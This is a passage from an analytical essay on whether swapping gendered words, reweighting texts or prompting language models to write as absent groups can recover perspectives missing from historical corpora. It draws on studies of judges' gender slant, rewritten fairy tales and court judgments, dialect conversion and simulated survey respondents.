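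Baker Gillis repeated the analysis for every five years of the past century and found "husband" at the top of the women's list each time. The first employment term to appear on that list was "housework", in 1950. The first family word to appear on the men's list was "wife", in 2005.

Baker Gillis then measured how closely word embeddings associated employment words with men. The association weakened as women entered the workforce, and the two trends match closely ($R^2 = 0.88$). But any two quantities that change steadily over a century will correlate closely. Courts also hear more cases about working women when more women work, so the trend could come from the cases as well as from the judges. She does not compare male and female judges.

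Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, do compare them, using opinions from the US federal appeals courts. They trained a separate set of word embeddings on the majority opinions of each judge and calculated the judge's "gender slant",

$$\text{slant} = \frac{(\vec{m} - \vec{f}) \cdot (\vec{c} - \vec{h})}{\lVert \vec{m} - \vec{f} \rVert \, \lVert \vec{c} - \vec{h} \rVert},$$

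where $\vec{m}$, $\vec{f}$, $\vec{c}$ and $\vec{h}$ are average vectors for words about men, women, careers and families. The slant is close to 1 if a judge's language links men with careers and women with families, 0 if it has no such pattern, and negative if the pattern is reversed. The average was 0.19.

The method needs a lot of text, so the study covers only the 139 judges with at least 1.5 million words, 17 of them women. The women's slant was half a standard deviation lower than the men's, and 0.59 standard deviations lower after adjusting for age, party, religion, law school and court. Age made at least as much difference. Judges born in the 1930s had a slant about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than those born before 1920, although some of this may reflect the cases they heard. Among judges with the same number of children, those with a daughter had a slant about half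 a standard deviation lower, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Slant also correlates with how judges vote. Appeals courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so Ash and colleagues could compare judges who heard similar cases. Judges whose slant was one standard deviation higher were 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights. In these cases, the appointing president's party predicted votes much better than the judge's sex did. After allowing for slant and other characteristics, Democratic appointees voted against expanding women's rights 14 points less often than Republican appointees. Women did so 3 points less often than men, a difference that could be due to chance.

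Even opinions with the same result differed in attitude. Without seeing a machine score, a law student read pairs of opinions that all favoured women's rights and judged which opinion in each pair showed more empathy for women. The student tended to find less empathy in the opinions of judges with a high slant.

Applying CDA to a judge's opinions should bring the slant close to zero, but the reasoning and the rulings would remain. If the judge had rejected a woman's claim of discrimination, the copy would reject a man's claim for the same reasons.

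Slant may also affect who writes judicial opinions. On each three-judge panel, a senior judge chooses who writes the majority opinion. Ash and colleagues report that senior judges with a slant one standard deviation higher were 1.7 percentage points less likely to choose a woman.

### Encyclopedia entries

An encyclopedia can treat women unequally in how it describes them and in which women it includes. Fast and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Wagner and others, which found that Wikipedia's biographies of women focus disproportionately on romantic relationships and family.

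CDA suits this problem fairly well. Dinan and colleagues' Wikipedia data had about ten examples about men for every one about women. Suppose that 5% of the sentences about men and 16% of those about women concern romance or family. After CDA, the figure for both is

$$\frac{10 \times 5\% + 1 \times 16\%}{11} = 6\%.$$

Women's biographies would then read much like men's and focus mainly on their work. A fairer encyclopedia might well do the same, though it might also say more about men's families.

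CDA adds no information about real women who have no encyclopedia entry. When Donna Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2018, English Wikipedia had no article about her, and a reviewer had declined a draft that May. Swapping the gendered words in male physicists' biographies would have added many female physicists to the corpus, but all of them would have been fictional. An article about Strickland required someone to research her work and write about it.

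### "Beauty and the Beast", swapped and retold

Comparing versions of a single story can show differences that word counts miss. For *Gender Swapped Fairy Tales* (2020), Karrie Fransman and Jonathan Plackett ran tales from Andrew Lang's Victorian collections through an algorithm that swapped the gendered words and left the rest unchanged. Angela Carter's *The Bloody Chamber* (1979) retells several old tales in new words. Both books include a version of "Beauty and the Beast".

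In Lang's version, a ruined merchant picks a rose from the Beast's garden for his daughter Beauty. The Beast spares his life on condition that one of his daughters comes willingly to the castle. Beauty goes and treats the Beast kindly but refuses his proposals. After a visit home, she returns to find him close to death. She agrees to marry him, and he turns into a prince.

The algorithm turns the merchant into a mother, Beauty into a son called Handsome, and the Beast into a princess under a spell. Readers may be startled to see a mother hand over her son, and may notice for the first time how easily the father hands over his daughter in the original. But the swap doesn't change the plot, in which a child is given up to settle a parent's debt and patience is rewarded with marriage.

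In "The Tiger's Bride", one of Angela Carter's two versions of "Beauty and the Beast", the daughter narrates, and begins by saying that her father lost her to the Beast at cards. The Beast asks only to see her naked, and she refuses. Later he shows her his own tiger's body, and she undresses too. When she is free to go home, she sends her father a clockwork maid in her place and returns to the Beast, who licks away her skin until she has fur.

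| | Lang's version | Swapped version | "The Tiger's Bride" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells the story | An outside narrator | An outside narrator | The daughter |
| The wrong that starts the plot | A father takes a rose | A mother takes a rose | A father gambles away his daughter |
| Who pays for it | His daughter | Her son | His daughter |
| Who changes shape | The Beast, into a prince | The Beast, into a princess | The daughter, into a tiger |

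Carter keeps the sexes of the original characters, so a test that counted men and women would find little difference between her story and Lang's. But she changes who is wronged. In Lang's tale, the merchant offends the Beast by taking the rose, and his daughter's departure is a sad consequence. In Carter's, the offence is staking a daughter at cards, and the daughter describes it herself.

The author's sex alone cannot explain this change. Lang's version comes from a tale that a woman, Gabrielle-Suzanne de Villeneuve, published in 1740. Carter wrote more than two centuries later, after a decade of feminist argument about marriage and property. A corpus with equal numbers of male and female authors could contain many tales like Villeneuve's and few like Carter's.

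### Real cases with new judgments

Carter was free to change the plot. Legal scholars have attempted a stricter kind of rewriting in the Feminist Judgments projects, where they take a real case and write the judgment that a feminist judge might have given. They may use only the precedents and principles available at the time, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Scottish Feminist Judgments Project*, which lists similar projects in Canada, Australia, India, Mexico and elsewhere. The English project published more than 20 such judgments in 2010. Its organisers, as REF's *The Feminist Judgments Project* explains, had observed that feminist legal scholarship was thriving in universities but had little influence on judges. (REF is the British assessment of university research.)

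These judgments come closer than Carter's story to showing what a different writer adds, because the facts and the law stay fixed. One of the rewritten cases is *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), in which the US Supreme Court first recognised that a hostile working environment can be a form of sex discrimination.

Mechelle Vinson was nineteen when she applied for a job at the bank in 1974, as Green (2018) recounts in *Was Sexual Harassment Law a Mistake?*. She testified that Sidney Taylor, a vice president, had pressed her for sex over several years and that she had given in because she feared losing her job. Taylor denied it. The Court ruled in Vinson's favour, but Justice Rehnquist wrote in its opinion that a complainant's dress and sexually provocative speech were relevant to whether she had welcomed the advances. The opinion did not settle when an employer is liable for a supervisor's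 conduct. Tiscione and Onwuachi-Willig (2016), in *Rewrite of Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson, 477 US 57 (1986)*, describe the decision as welcome to feminists but problematic for plaintiffs.

Angela Onwuachi-Willig wrote the new opinion as if she had been one of the justices. Rehnquist does not mention that Vinson and Taylor were both African American. Onwuachi-Willig emphasizes race and its history in the treatment of women and rape. In *Harassment Because of Sex*, she also examines whether it matters that Vinson's participation was "voluntary", whether her clothes and speech are relevant, and whether a bank is automatically liable for its supervisors even if nobody told it about the harassment.

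Another question in the new opinion is whether the trial court was wrong to exclude evidence from other women, who claimed that Taylor had harassed them too and that they had seen him harass Vinson. Green argues that the records of harassment cases contained wider stories of this kind, about several victims and the organisation around them, but that most judges did not hear them.

Vinson had already won in the Supreme Court, so the rewriting could change mainly the reasoning. That can matter more than the result, because later courts apply the reasoning to other women's cases.

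Swapping the gendered words in Rehnquist's opinion would produce a text in which a female vice president harasses a young man, and his clothes may be evidence that he welcomed it. The rule about dress would apply to men and women alike, as it already did in principle. Swapping racial terms would not change the descriptions of Vinson and Taylor, because the opinion never gives their race. A program that had only the opinion could not restore the other women's testimony. Onwuachi-Willig could make her additions because she knew facts that Rehnquist had left out and judged them relevant.

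Sometimes the outcome changes as well. In *Etsitty v. Utah Transit Authority*, a federal appeals court ruled that a bus company had not broken the law by firing a transgender driver who used women's restrooms along her route. The court reasoned that the law against sex discrimination did not cover transgender status, and that the company had in any case fired her over her use of restrooms. The new opinion in *Feminist Judgments* finds that the company did break the law. In the Australian collection, most of the new judgments reach a different result from the original. In seven cases the writers keep the result but change the account of the facts, the legal reasoning or both.

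These proportions do not show how often a fairer judiciary would have decided differently. The fifteen decisions in *Feminist Judgments*, the American collection edited by McGinley and Porter, are ones where feminist analysis would have changed the result or the reasoning, so cases where it would have changed neither are missing. The writers also know how the law developed after the original decisions, even if they cite only earlier precedents. And they represent feminist legal thought, which some male judges shared but many female judges did not.

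### Which women were able to write

Comparisons between male and female writers depend on which women managed to write, and someone had usually selected those women. Presidents nominated and the Senate confirmed all 17 female judges in Ash and colleagues' sample. If those in power preferred women who thought as they did, the measured gap between male and female judges is smaller than it would have been under fair selection. It could also be larger, if the women who persisted in a hostile profession were unusually committed to changing it. The data are not enough to determine whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

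Publishers selected novelists in a similar way. Wattpad writers don't need a publisher, but readers rate their stories. Fast and colleagues found that "strong" female characters were the best predictor of a low rating, ahead of domestic men. An author who wants an audience therefore has some reason to keep to the stereotypes, whatever she thinks of them. Men and women on Wattpad may write similarly partly because both write what they expect readers to like.

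Reweighting existing writers would carry these pressures into the corpus, because it multiplies the texts women published under them. For some groups, too little writing exists to reweight. Klein borrows the historian Jessica Marie Johnson's term "null values" for gaps in the archive that researchers should hold open for people known to have existed but whose stories are lost. Counterfactual augmentation would fill such a gap with a swapped sentence about someone else.

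Even a woman with the authority to write may leave out part of her view. Lady Hale, for many years the only woman among Britain's most senior judges, sat on *EM (Lebanon)*, an asylum case about a mother and her child. If they had returned to Lebanon, a violent, absent father would have gained custody of the child. According to Law Gazette's *The low down*, Hale later said that the judges decided the case from the child's point of view instead of the mother's, and that this put them on stronger legal ground. The mother and child were allowed to stay, but the judgment contains less than it might have about what the law had done to the mother.

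## Asking a model to write as the absent author

Angela Carter and Angela Onwuachi-Willig showed what a new writer can add to an old text, but people can rewrite only a limited number of tales and judgments. A language model could write on behalf of an absent group across a whole corpus. Unlike CDA and rewriting models, this approach is meant to change the writer.

### Changing the dialect

The most modest version changes only the writer's grammar. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that converts Standard American English into 50 other dialects. Its rules come from an atlas of English varieties, in which 87 linguists recorded 235 grammatical features and how common each one is. The program covers 189 of these features.

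One rule produces a passive found in Colloquial Singapore English. Given "The boy was scolded by his teacher", the program works as follows:

1. It finds the person affected (the boy), the agent (his teacher) and the main verb.
2. It puts "give" after the person affected.
3. It puts the agent after "give".
4. It adds the main verb in its base form.

The result is "The boy give his teacher scold", which means the same as the original. The program always applies a rule if the feature is obligatory in the target dialect, but only 30% of the time if the feature is rare.

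To check the rules, 72 speakers of ten dialects looked at about 19,000 pairs of sentences and marked any changes that seemed ungrammatical. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and none fell below 81%. Accuracy was lower for whole sentences because small errors accumulate. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the questions converted into Chicano English and 66.1% of those converted into Indian English, which differs from standard English in more ways.

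Training on the converted text helps models understand people who write in these dialects. A model trained on standard questions had an F1 score of 81.8 on standard test questions and 77.7 on Indian English questions that speakers of the dialect had corrected. Training on converted questions raised the Indian English score to 80.5.

Ziems and colleagues wrote their dialect conversion rules to preserve meaning, so the right answer to a question stays the same after conversion. "A wife should obey her husband" therefore expresses the same opinion in any dialect. Converting a whole corpus could mislead a model by attributing the opinions of people who wrote standard English to people who didn't. The rules also leave vocabulary unchanged, and the atlas relies on interviews with speakers, who may write differently from how they talk.

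### Simulated survey respondents

Persona prompting means instructing a language model to write or answer as a member of a stated group, for example with "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America." The instruction becomes part of the text the model continues, so it changes the probabilities of the words that follow. A developer could use such prompts to generate diaries, sermons or legal opinions and train a new model on them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, where researchers can compare the model's answers with those of real people.

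The best-known positive result is from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They used facts such as race, sex, age, ideology, party and churchgoing to write first-person backstories for real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a major survey of voters. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for".

Using real respondents corrects for the unrepresentative mix of people who write online. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, then

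$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\, P_{\text{survey}}(B).$$

The survey determines how often each kind of person appears, and the model supplies that person's probable vote. This resembles reweighting, except that the weights apply to simulated people instead of existing texts. The method works only if the model is right about each kind of person.

GPT-3's answers matched the respondents' reported votes 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. The 2020 result is a prediction, because the model's training text ended in 2019. In another test, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe a political party. Judges who did not know the source thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, against 33% by chance.

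The voting result is less impressive than it looks, because the backstories include party and ideology, which strongly predict a person's vote. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but 59%, 62% and 53% for independents who leaned towards neither party, which is not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. But an absent author is more like the independents, since nobody can ask her for her opinions and put them in the prompt.

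### Text about a group and text by it

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether a model's answers under a persona resemble those of the group or an outsider's idea of them. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. In the summer of 2023, four models, including GPT-4, answered under the same identities, with 100 answers per question.

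Wang and colleagues then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the insiders' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, some based on wording and others on meaning or on the opinion expressed. With four models, that makes 24 comparisons for each question and identity.

When asked what it is like to be a member of the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' versions than to members' own in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' versions in over half of the comparisons for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z. Wang and colleagues report no such majority for the other identities, and the personas made little difference when the task was to judge whether a message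 was toxic.

When a model was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer opened with regret at not being able to see the details of the US-Mexico border. Blind people have opinions about immigration that have nothing to do with seeing a border, but this is what a sighted person might expect them to bring up.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that online text rarely records who wrote it. Text that names a group is often written about that group by outsiders. This would explain the results both for White people, who seldom mention their own race, and for groups that other people often discuss.

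The invented marriage corpus shows how large the effect could be. It has 200 sentences about women, 140 by men and 60 by women. Suppose a model has learned the corpus but can't tell who wrote which sentence. If someone asks it to write about wives as a woman would, it can only draw on all 200. The share of its sentences that call for obedience will be

$$r = w\,r_{\text{in}} + (1 - w)\,r_{\text{out}},$$

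where $w$ is the share of the text written by insiders, and $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are the rates among insiders and outsiders. Here $r = 0.3 \times 3\% + 0.7 \times 70\%$, or about 50%, far above the women's own 3%. The persona would bring up wives' wages in 6% of its sentences, compared with 20% of the women's. If no woman had written anything, $w$ would be 0 and the persona would repeat what men wrote about women.

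Wang and colleagues found that replacing "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought a model's answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way and not in every model. This supports their explanation, because names often appear on texts as bylines and so may lead a model to text by a group more reliably than a label does. The remedy doesn't work for blind or non-binary people, because names don't indicate either trait.

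### Less variety than real people

The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every model, identity and measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three points. Non-binary personas often complained that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Wang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, but GPT-4 produced gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

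They blame the penalty used in training, which they say rewards a model for giving the most likely answer. This is doubtful, because a model that had learned its corpus perfectly would give minority answers as often as people wrote them.

A better explanation may be the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a chatbot gave the same answer to all 200 separate requests. The same model correctly put the split at 70% to 30% when asked how answers would be distributed. Asking for the distribution more than halved the distance from human survey results.

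As a workaround, a developer generating a corpus could ask a model what opinions a group holds and in what proportions, then request texts that express each one. The texts would be more varied, but the proportions would still be the model's estimate, based partly on what outsiders wrote about the group.

### Measuring caricature

A model writing as a persona can also turn every subject into a discussion of that persona's identity. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) call a simulation a caricature if it is recognisably different from an ordinary answer and exaggerates the traits that set the persona apart. They had GPT-4 write forum posts and interview answers for 15 personas, including a neutral "person", with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic.

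To test the first condition, they trained a classifier to tell a persona's posts from those of the neutral "person". For the second, they also generated text by the neutral "person" on the topic and text by the persona with no topic. The words that distinguish these two sets define a direction $v$ from topic to persona. If $S_{p,t}$ is the text being tested, $S_t$ the neutral text and $S_p$ the text with no topic, the exaggeration score is

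$$\frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, v) - \cos(S_t, v)}{\cos(S_p, v) - \cos(S_t, v)},$$

where $\cos$ is the average similarity between the texts and the direction. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic as a neutral "person" would. A score of 1 means that it might as well have had no topic.

In the forum posts, caricature scores were highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the non-binary persona wrote about identity. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so Cheng and colleagues recommend specific topics. For a generated corpus, this would mean asking for a letter about a particular unpaid wage rather than for a woman's thoughts on marriage.

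A low score doesn't guarantee a good simulation. The "woman" persona scored low, yet even without a topic it praised its new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues present the score as a test for one of several faults. They also note that caricature will matter more if developers train future models on generated text, since those models could learn and amplify the exaggerations.

### What has improved

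Later tests found many of the same faults when the prompt gave only a group label. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared five models and found that self-descriptions varied least for non-binary personas and were among the most varied for male personas. In two of the models, simulated opinions were further from real ones than random answers were.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared personas with survey respondents in South Korea. Across demographic groups, the personas' level of support for an option was off by 29 percentage points on average. Two personas of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. On an environmental question, support was lowest among personas over 60, at 32%, but 53% of real people over 60 supported the option, compared with 49% of those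 in their twenties.

Results improve greatly when the prompt contains a person's own words. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using an AI voice interviewer. In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, predicted each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions from different kinds of information.

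| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Paragraph written by the participant | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts alone were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. They matched the person's actual answers 61% of the time, but matched the predictions the model made with no information about the person 75% of the time. When the model was given the interview and survey answers, its predictions matched the person's actual answers 73% of the time and the no-information predictions 64% of the time.

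Interviews also reduced the distortions in the sample as a whole. Answers based on demographic facts alone varied 70% as much as people's did, while those based on interviews and survey responses varied 87% as much. Newer models are not better in every respect, since Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o lost little variety even with demographic facts alone.

When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a model might be able to infer a good deal about a person's other opinions from a few pages of their testimony. The participants were living Americans, though, and the models had presumably been trained on plenty of text by people like them. For someone who left no words, only the demographic facts remain, and in this study those were nearly useless for predicting an individual's opinions.

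### Models that have read only old text

A present-day model asked to write as a Victorian brings in knowledge and norms from later periods. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tentatively concludes that reliable simulation may require a model trained on prose from the period.

Several such models now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* describes one with 7.24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Among related work, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models whose training text stops at dates between 1913 and 1946. Talkie is among the largest, with 13 billion parameters. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and case law.

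The cut-off dates seem to work. The 1913 model was tested on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models predicted the descriptions less well when the events came after their cut-off dates, whereas a modern model predicted them about equally well across the whole period.

A historical model asked to write as a wife in 1850 may well give her the opinions that men of 1850 expected her to hold, though it won't give her those of a modern feminist. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained only on literature, periodicals and parliamentary records from 1800 to 1875. The model keeps the period's prejudices about empire and gender, which the paper counts as "archival honesty". Keeping them is useful for studying the prejudices, but it doesn't help to supply the missing writing of the people whom Parliament excluded.

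### Testing a model on writers it has not read

A defender of persona prompting can reply that a few dissenting writers might be enough for a model to learn how their position shaped their views and work out what others in that position would have written. For example, it might infer from the invented corpus's 12 sentences about wages that wives would also object to a husband's control over their children.

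*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) offers the best support for this reply. Models trained further on real survey answers became better at predicting the opinions of groups missing from that training. The paper leaves open why this works and when it might fail. The groups were missing only from the survey data, and the models had presumably been trained earlier on web text written by some of their members. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the opinions of a group whose writing was absent from all of its training data.

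The corpus itself can't settle the question. The 12 sentences fit a world in which most women resented the law, and also one in which most accepted it and a few did not. A model could write convincing letters for either. To choose between them, researchers need testimony that the model has not read, such as diaries found after its training or texts deliberately left out. A good test would have four parts:

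1. Remove everything written by the group from a historical corpus and train a model on the rest.
2. Give the model the date, place and circumstances of each excluded writer, and have it predict what the writer said about a particular subject.
3. Check whether its predictions are closer to the real testimony than outsiders' imitations from the same period are, and whether they reproduce disagreements within the group.
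4. Repeat the test with ten of the group's texts restored to the corpus, then with a hundred.

The last step would show how many dissenting writers a model needs. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* proposes a related comparison between models trained with and without the work of a group of writers, to study how the group affected opinions about marriage.

The nearest existing test is the benchmark in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, books by women and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. Many questions specify a point of view. In one, the model must answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922 when asked how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had founded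 the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer, taken from a colonial government report, credits Macaulay with a decisive role.

In one version of the test, a model assigns a probability to each answer. On questions that ask for a passage from a stated point of view, Talkie gave a real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on web text. But each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 13% to 25%, and Talkie may have done barely better than chance. When models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than historical ones, but none was fully convincing.

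The benchmark was not designed to test whether a model can speak for a group whose writing it has never read. Underwood and colleagues checked four modern models for memorised books and found no sign of any, but Talkie was not among the four and may have trained on some of the source texts. They also began their selection of texts with Institutional Books 1.0, which supplied nearly all of the 1913 model's corpus. They recommend that researchers be able to exclude the benchmark's books from training, which would allow a cleaner test.

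*Beyond Recall* (2026) has suitable subjects but a similar problem. Its 14 autobiographers include Olaudah Equiano and Elizabeth Keckley, who had both been enslaved, and the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. All the books are in the public domain, and the paper acknowledges that the models were probably trained on them.

No test seems to meet all these conditions yet. Even a good result would apply most directly to people who could write and whose papers survived. Enslaved people whom the law kept from learning to read may have differed from Equiano in what they thought as well as in what they could record, and they left no diaries to check a model's account against.

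*Critical Confabulation* (2025) accepts this limit and uses models to write openly speculative stories about people missing from archives, constrained by the surviving evidence. The idea comes from the scholar Saidiya Hartman's method of critical fabulation. A reader who knows that such a story is speculative can judge it accordingly. But if a developer adds thousands of these stories to a training corpus without stating in the text that they are speculative, a model trained on that corpus will have no way to tell them from testimony.

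## Whether missing perspectives can be recovered from existing text

CDA, reweighting and persona prompting all start from text that somebody wrote and somebody else kept. Philosophers, lawyers and historians have given three reasons to think that such methods cannot recover some missing perspectives. A person's sex or race may be inseparable from the life it shaped, people may have lacked words for part of what happened to them, and those who made and kept the records may have left some people out. These reasons are independent, and each faces a different objection.

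### Whether a group is a label

Swapping words is based on the assumption that sex and race can be changed without changing anything else about a person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this is a mistake about what these categories are.

Their argument depends on the difference between causal and constitutive relations. When a rock breaks a window, one thing acts on a separate thing. The hydrogen atoms in a water molecule are part of what it is rather than a cause of it, and without one of them the rest is no longer water. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that beliefs and practices make up a religion in the same way. A statistician could draw a diagram with "Catholic" in one box and "Sunday Mass" in another, then ask what would follow if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays and nothing else about Catholicism changed. The question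 makes little sense, because Catholicism without the Mass would be another religion. A single Catholic can miss Mass on Sunday without changing its place in the religion.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that sex as a social status is partly made up of the practices around it. In England in 1850, a married woman generally could not own personal property, keep her wages, make a contract or sue in her own name. On this view, these restrictions were part of what it was to be a wife. Changing "husband" to "wife" in a text leaves the legal position it describes unchanged, so the copy describes a man's situation under a woman's name and cannot show what a real wife would have done or thought. The reverse happens when Queen Victoria becomes King Victor, who has to live with his mother until he marries, because the copy gives a man a restriction that applied to an unmarried woman.

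Sometimes people did not even get the legal status that went with the word for their group. A Missouri statute made it a crime to force "any woman" into sex. In 1855, as Melton McLaurin recounts in *Celia, a Slave* (1991), lawyers argued that the statute protected Celia, an enslaved woman who had killed the owner who repeatedly raped her. The judge refused to tell the jury that it did, and the state hanged her. A program that changed a white woman to a Black woman in a Missouri judgment of the period would give her a protection that the court denied Celia.

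Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, compares changing only a person's race to changing a country from Germany to Uruguay while holding everything else about it constant. Once the history, language and institutions are set aside, nothing recognisable remains to change. Race differs from freckles, which are only marks on the skin, because centuries of slavery, segregation and law gave racial categories their meaning. That history also affected where people lived, which schools they attended and how others judged them.

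Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also argue that it can be unclear whether a counterfactual is true. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." On a standard account in philosophy, this is true if Nora is admitted in the possible worlds most similar to ours where she is not Latina. But "most similar" is vague. Nora could have the same life and tick a different box on the form, or she could have different parents, neighbours and schools. The sentence might be true in one case and false in the other, and the facts don't determine which comparison is right. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state and defend their choice.

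Any claim about what women would have written in 1850 under fair access depends on a similar choice, such as whether to assume that the marriage law of the time still applied to them.

Many statisticians reject the constitutive view and treat sex as a cause like any other, but the swap fails on their view too. Let $D(s)$ be everything that follows from sex $s$ in a given society, such as schooling and property, and let $T(s, D)$ be a text about a person of sex $s$ with characteristics $D$. A text about a woman is then $T(w, D(w))$, but swapping a text about a man produces $T(w, D(m))$, which describes a woman with everything that followed from being a man.

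In a case that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools in the 1970s and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Comparing applicants within a department helps to show whether it treated men and women alike, but not what would have happened to a particular woman if she had been a man, since she might have applied to a different department. A causal theorist and a constructivist can therefore agree that a text with only its gender words swapped does not describe the counterfactual person, and disagree only about whether a better method could.

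### What name swaps on job applications measure

Experiments similar to CDA have produced some of the best-known evidence of discrimination. For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Résumés with typically white names received about one reply for every 10 sent, and those with typically Black names about one for every 15. It may seem puzzling that changing a name revealed so much if nobody can change race on its own.

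The usual answer is that these experiments, called audit studies, change what the employer perceives. Suppose $Y$ is the employer's decision, $x$ the rest of the résumé, and $b$ and $w$ the perception that an applicant is Black or white. The researcher estimates the average of

$$Y(b, x) - Y(w, x).$$

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but deny that the rest of an application means the same thing to an employer when the name is swapped. They cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans also led people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class and criminal record. In Kohler-Hausmann's example, an employer who knows how unequal a city's schools are may read the same high-school diploma differently depending on the applicant's name. Swapping names therefore measures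 the response to a name and everything it suggests.

A difference in responses is not automatically discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with the same résumé and wearing the same skirt. If employers prefer the woman, the skirt is part of the reason, because it means something different on a man. Whether they have treated him unfairly depends on what people think workplaces should expect of men and women. The moral question is easier in most audit studies, since hardly anyone defends rejecting an applicant named Lakisha who has the same qualifications as one named Emily.

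In an audit study, an employer who reads Lakisha's résumé makes a new decision, and that decision is the evidence. CDA collects no responses to its swapped texts. The success of audit studies therefore supports swapping as a way to test how people or models treat groups, as in the study of blame in Reddit disputes, but not as a way to find out what someone called Lakisha would have written about looking for work.

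The constitutive argument is also stronger for some texts than for others. Swapping the pronoun in "The doctor ran because she is late" loses almost nothing, because any doctor can be late. The same swap loses a great deal in a sermon on marriage or a judgment about property, so swapping is least reliable in the texts that state the corpus's norms most openly.

### Experience without a name

People make sense of their lives with shared language and concepts, which some groups have had little part in shaping. When this leaves a group unable to understand or explain an important part of its experience, Fricker calls it hermeneutical injustice (*Epistemic Injustice*, 2007).

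Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University for eight years. A professor there repeatedly groped her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She developed physical symptoms from the stress, asked for a transfer, did not get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not find the words to explain why she had left, and officials refused her claim because they said she had left for personal reasons. In 1975, the year after Mechelle Vinson started work at her bank, Wood and a group of other women, most of whom had similar stories, met to plan a public protest. They considered the terms "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before someone suggested "sexual harassment".

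CDA can only alter sentences that already exist. If no man had a word for what happened to Wood, no text by a man contains that word, and changing the pronouns cannot add it. This problem goes beyond the averaging formula assigning zero to sentences nobody wrote, because here the people with most reason to write the sentence did not yet have the means to do so.

*Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) draws on historians who argue that the idea of a heterosexual identity emerged only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as doctors were defining homosexuality. A word list that pairs "homosexual" with "heterosexual" treats the terms as symmetrical, even though the first began as a diagnosis and the second as the norm it was defined against. Calado also argues that any such pair leaves out whatever fits neither term. Swapping one listed term for the other therefore doesn't represent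 people for whom the language had no term.

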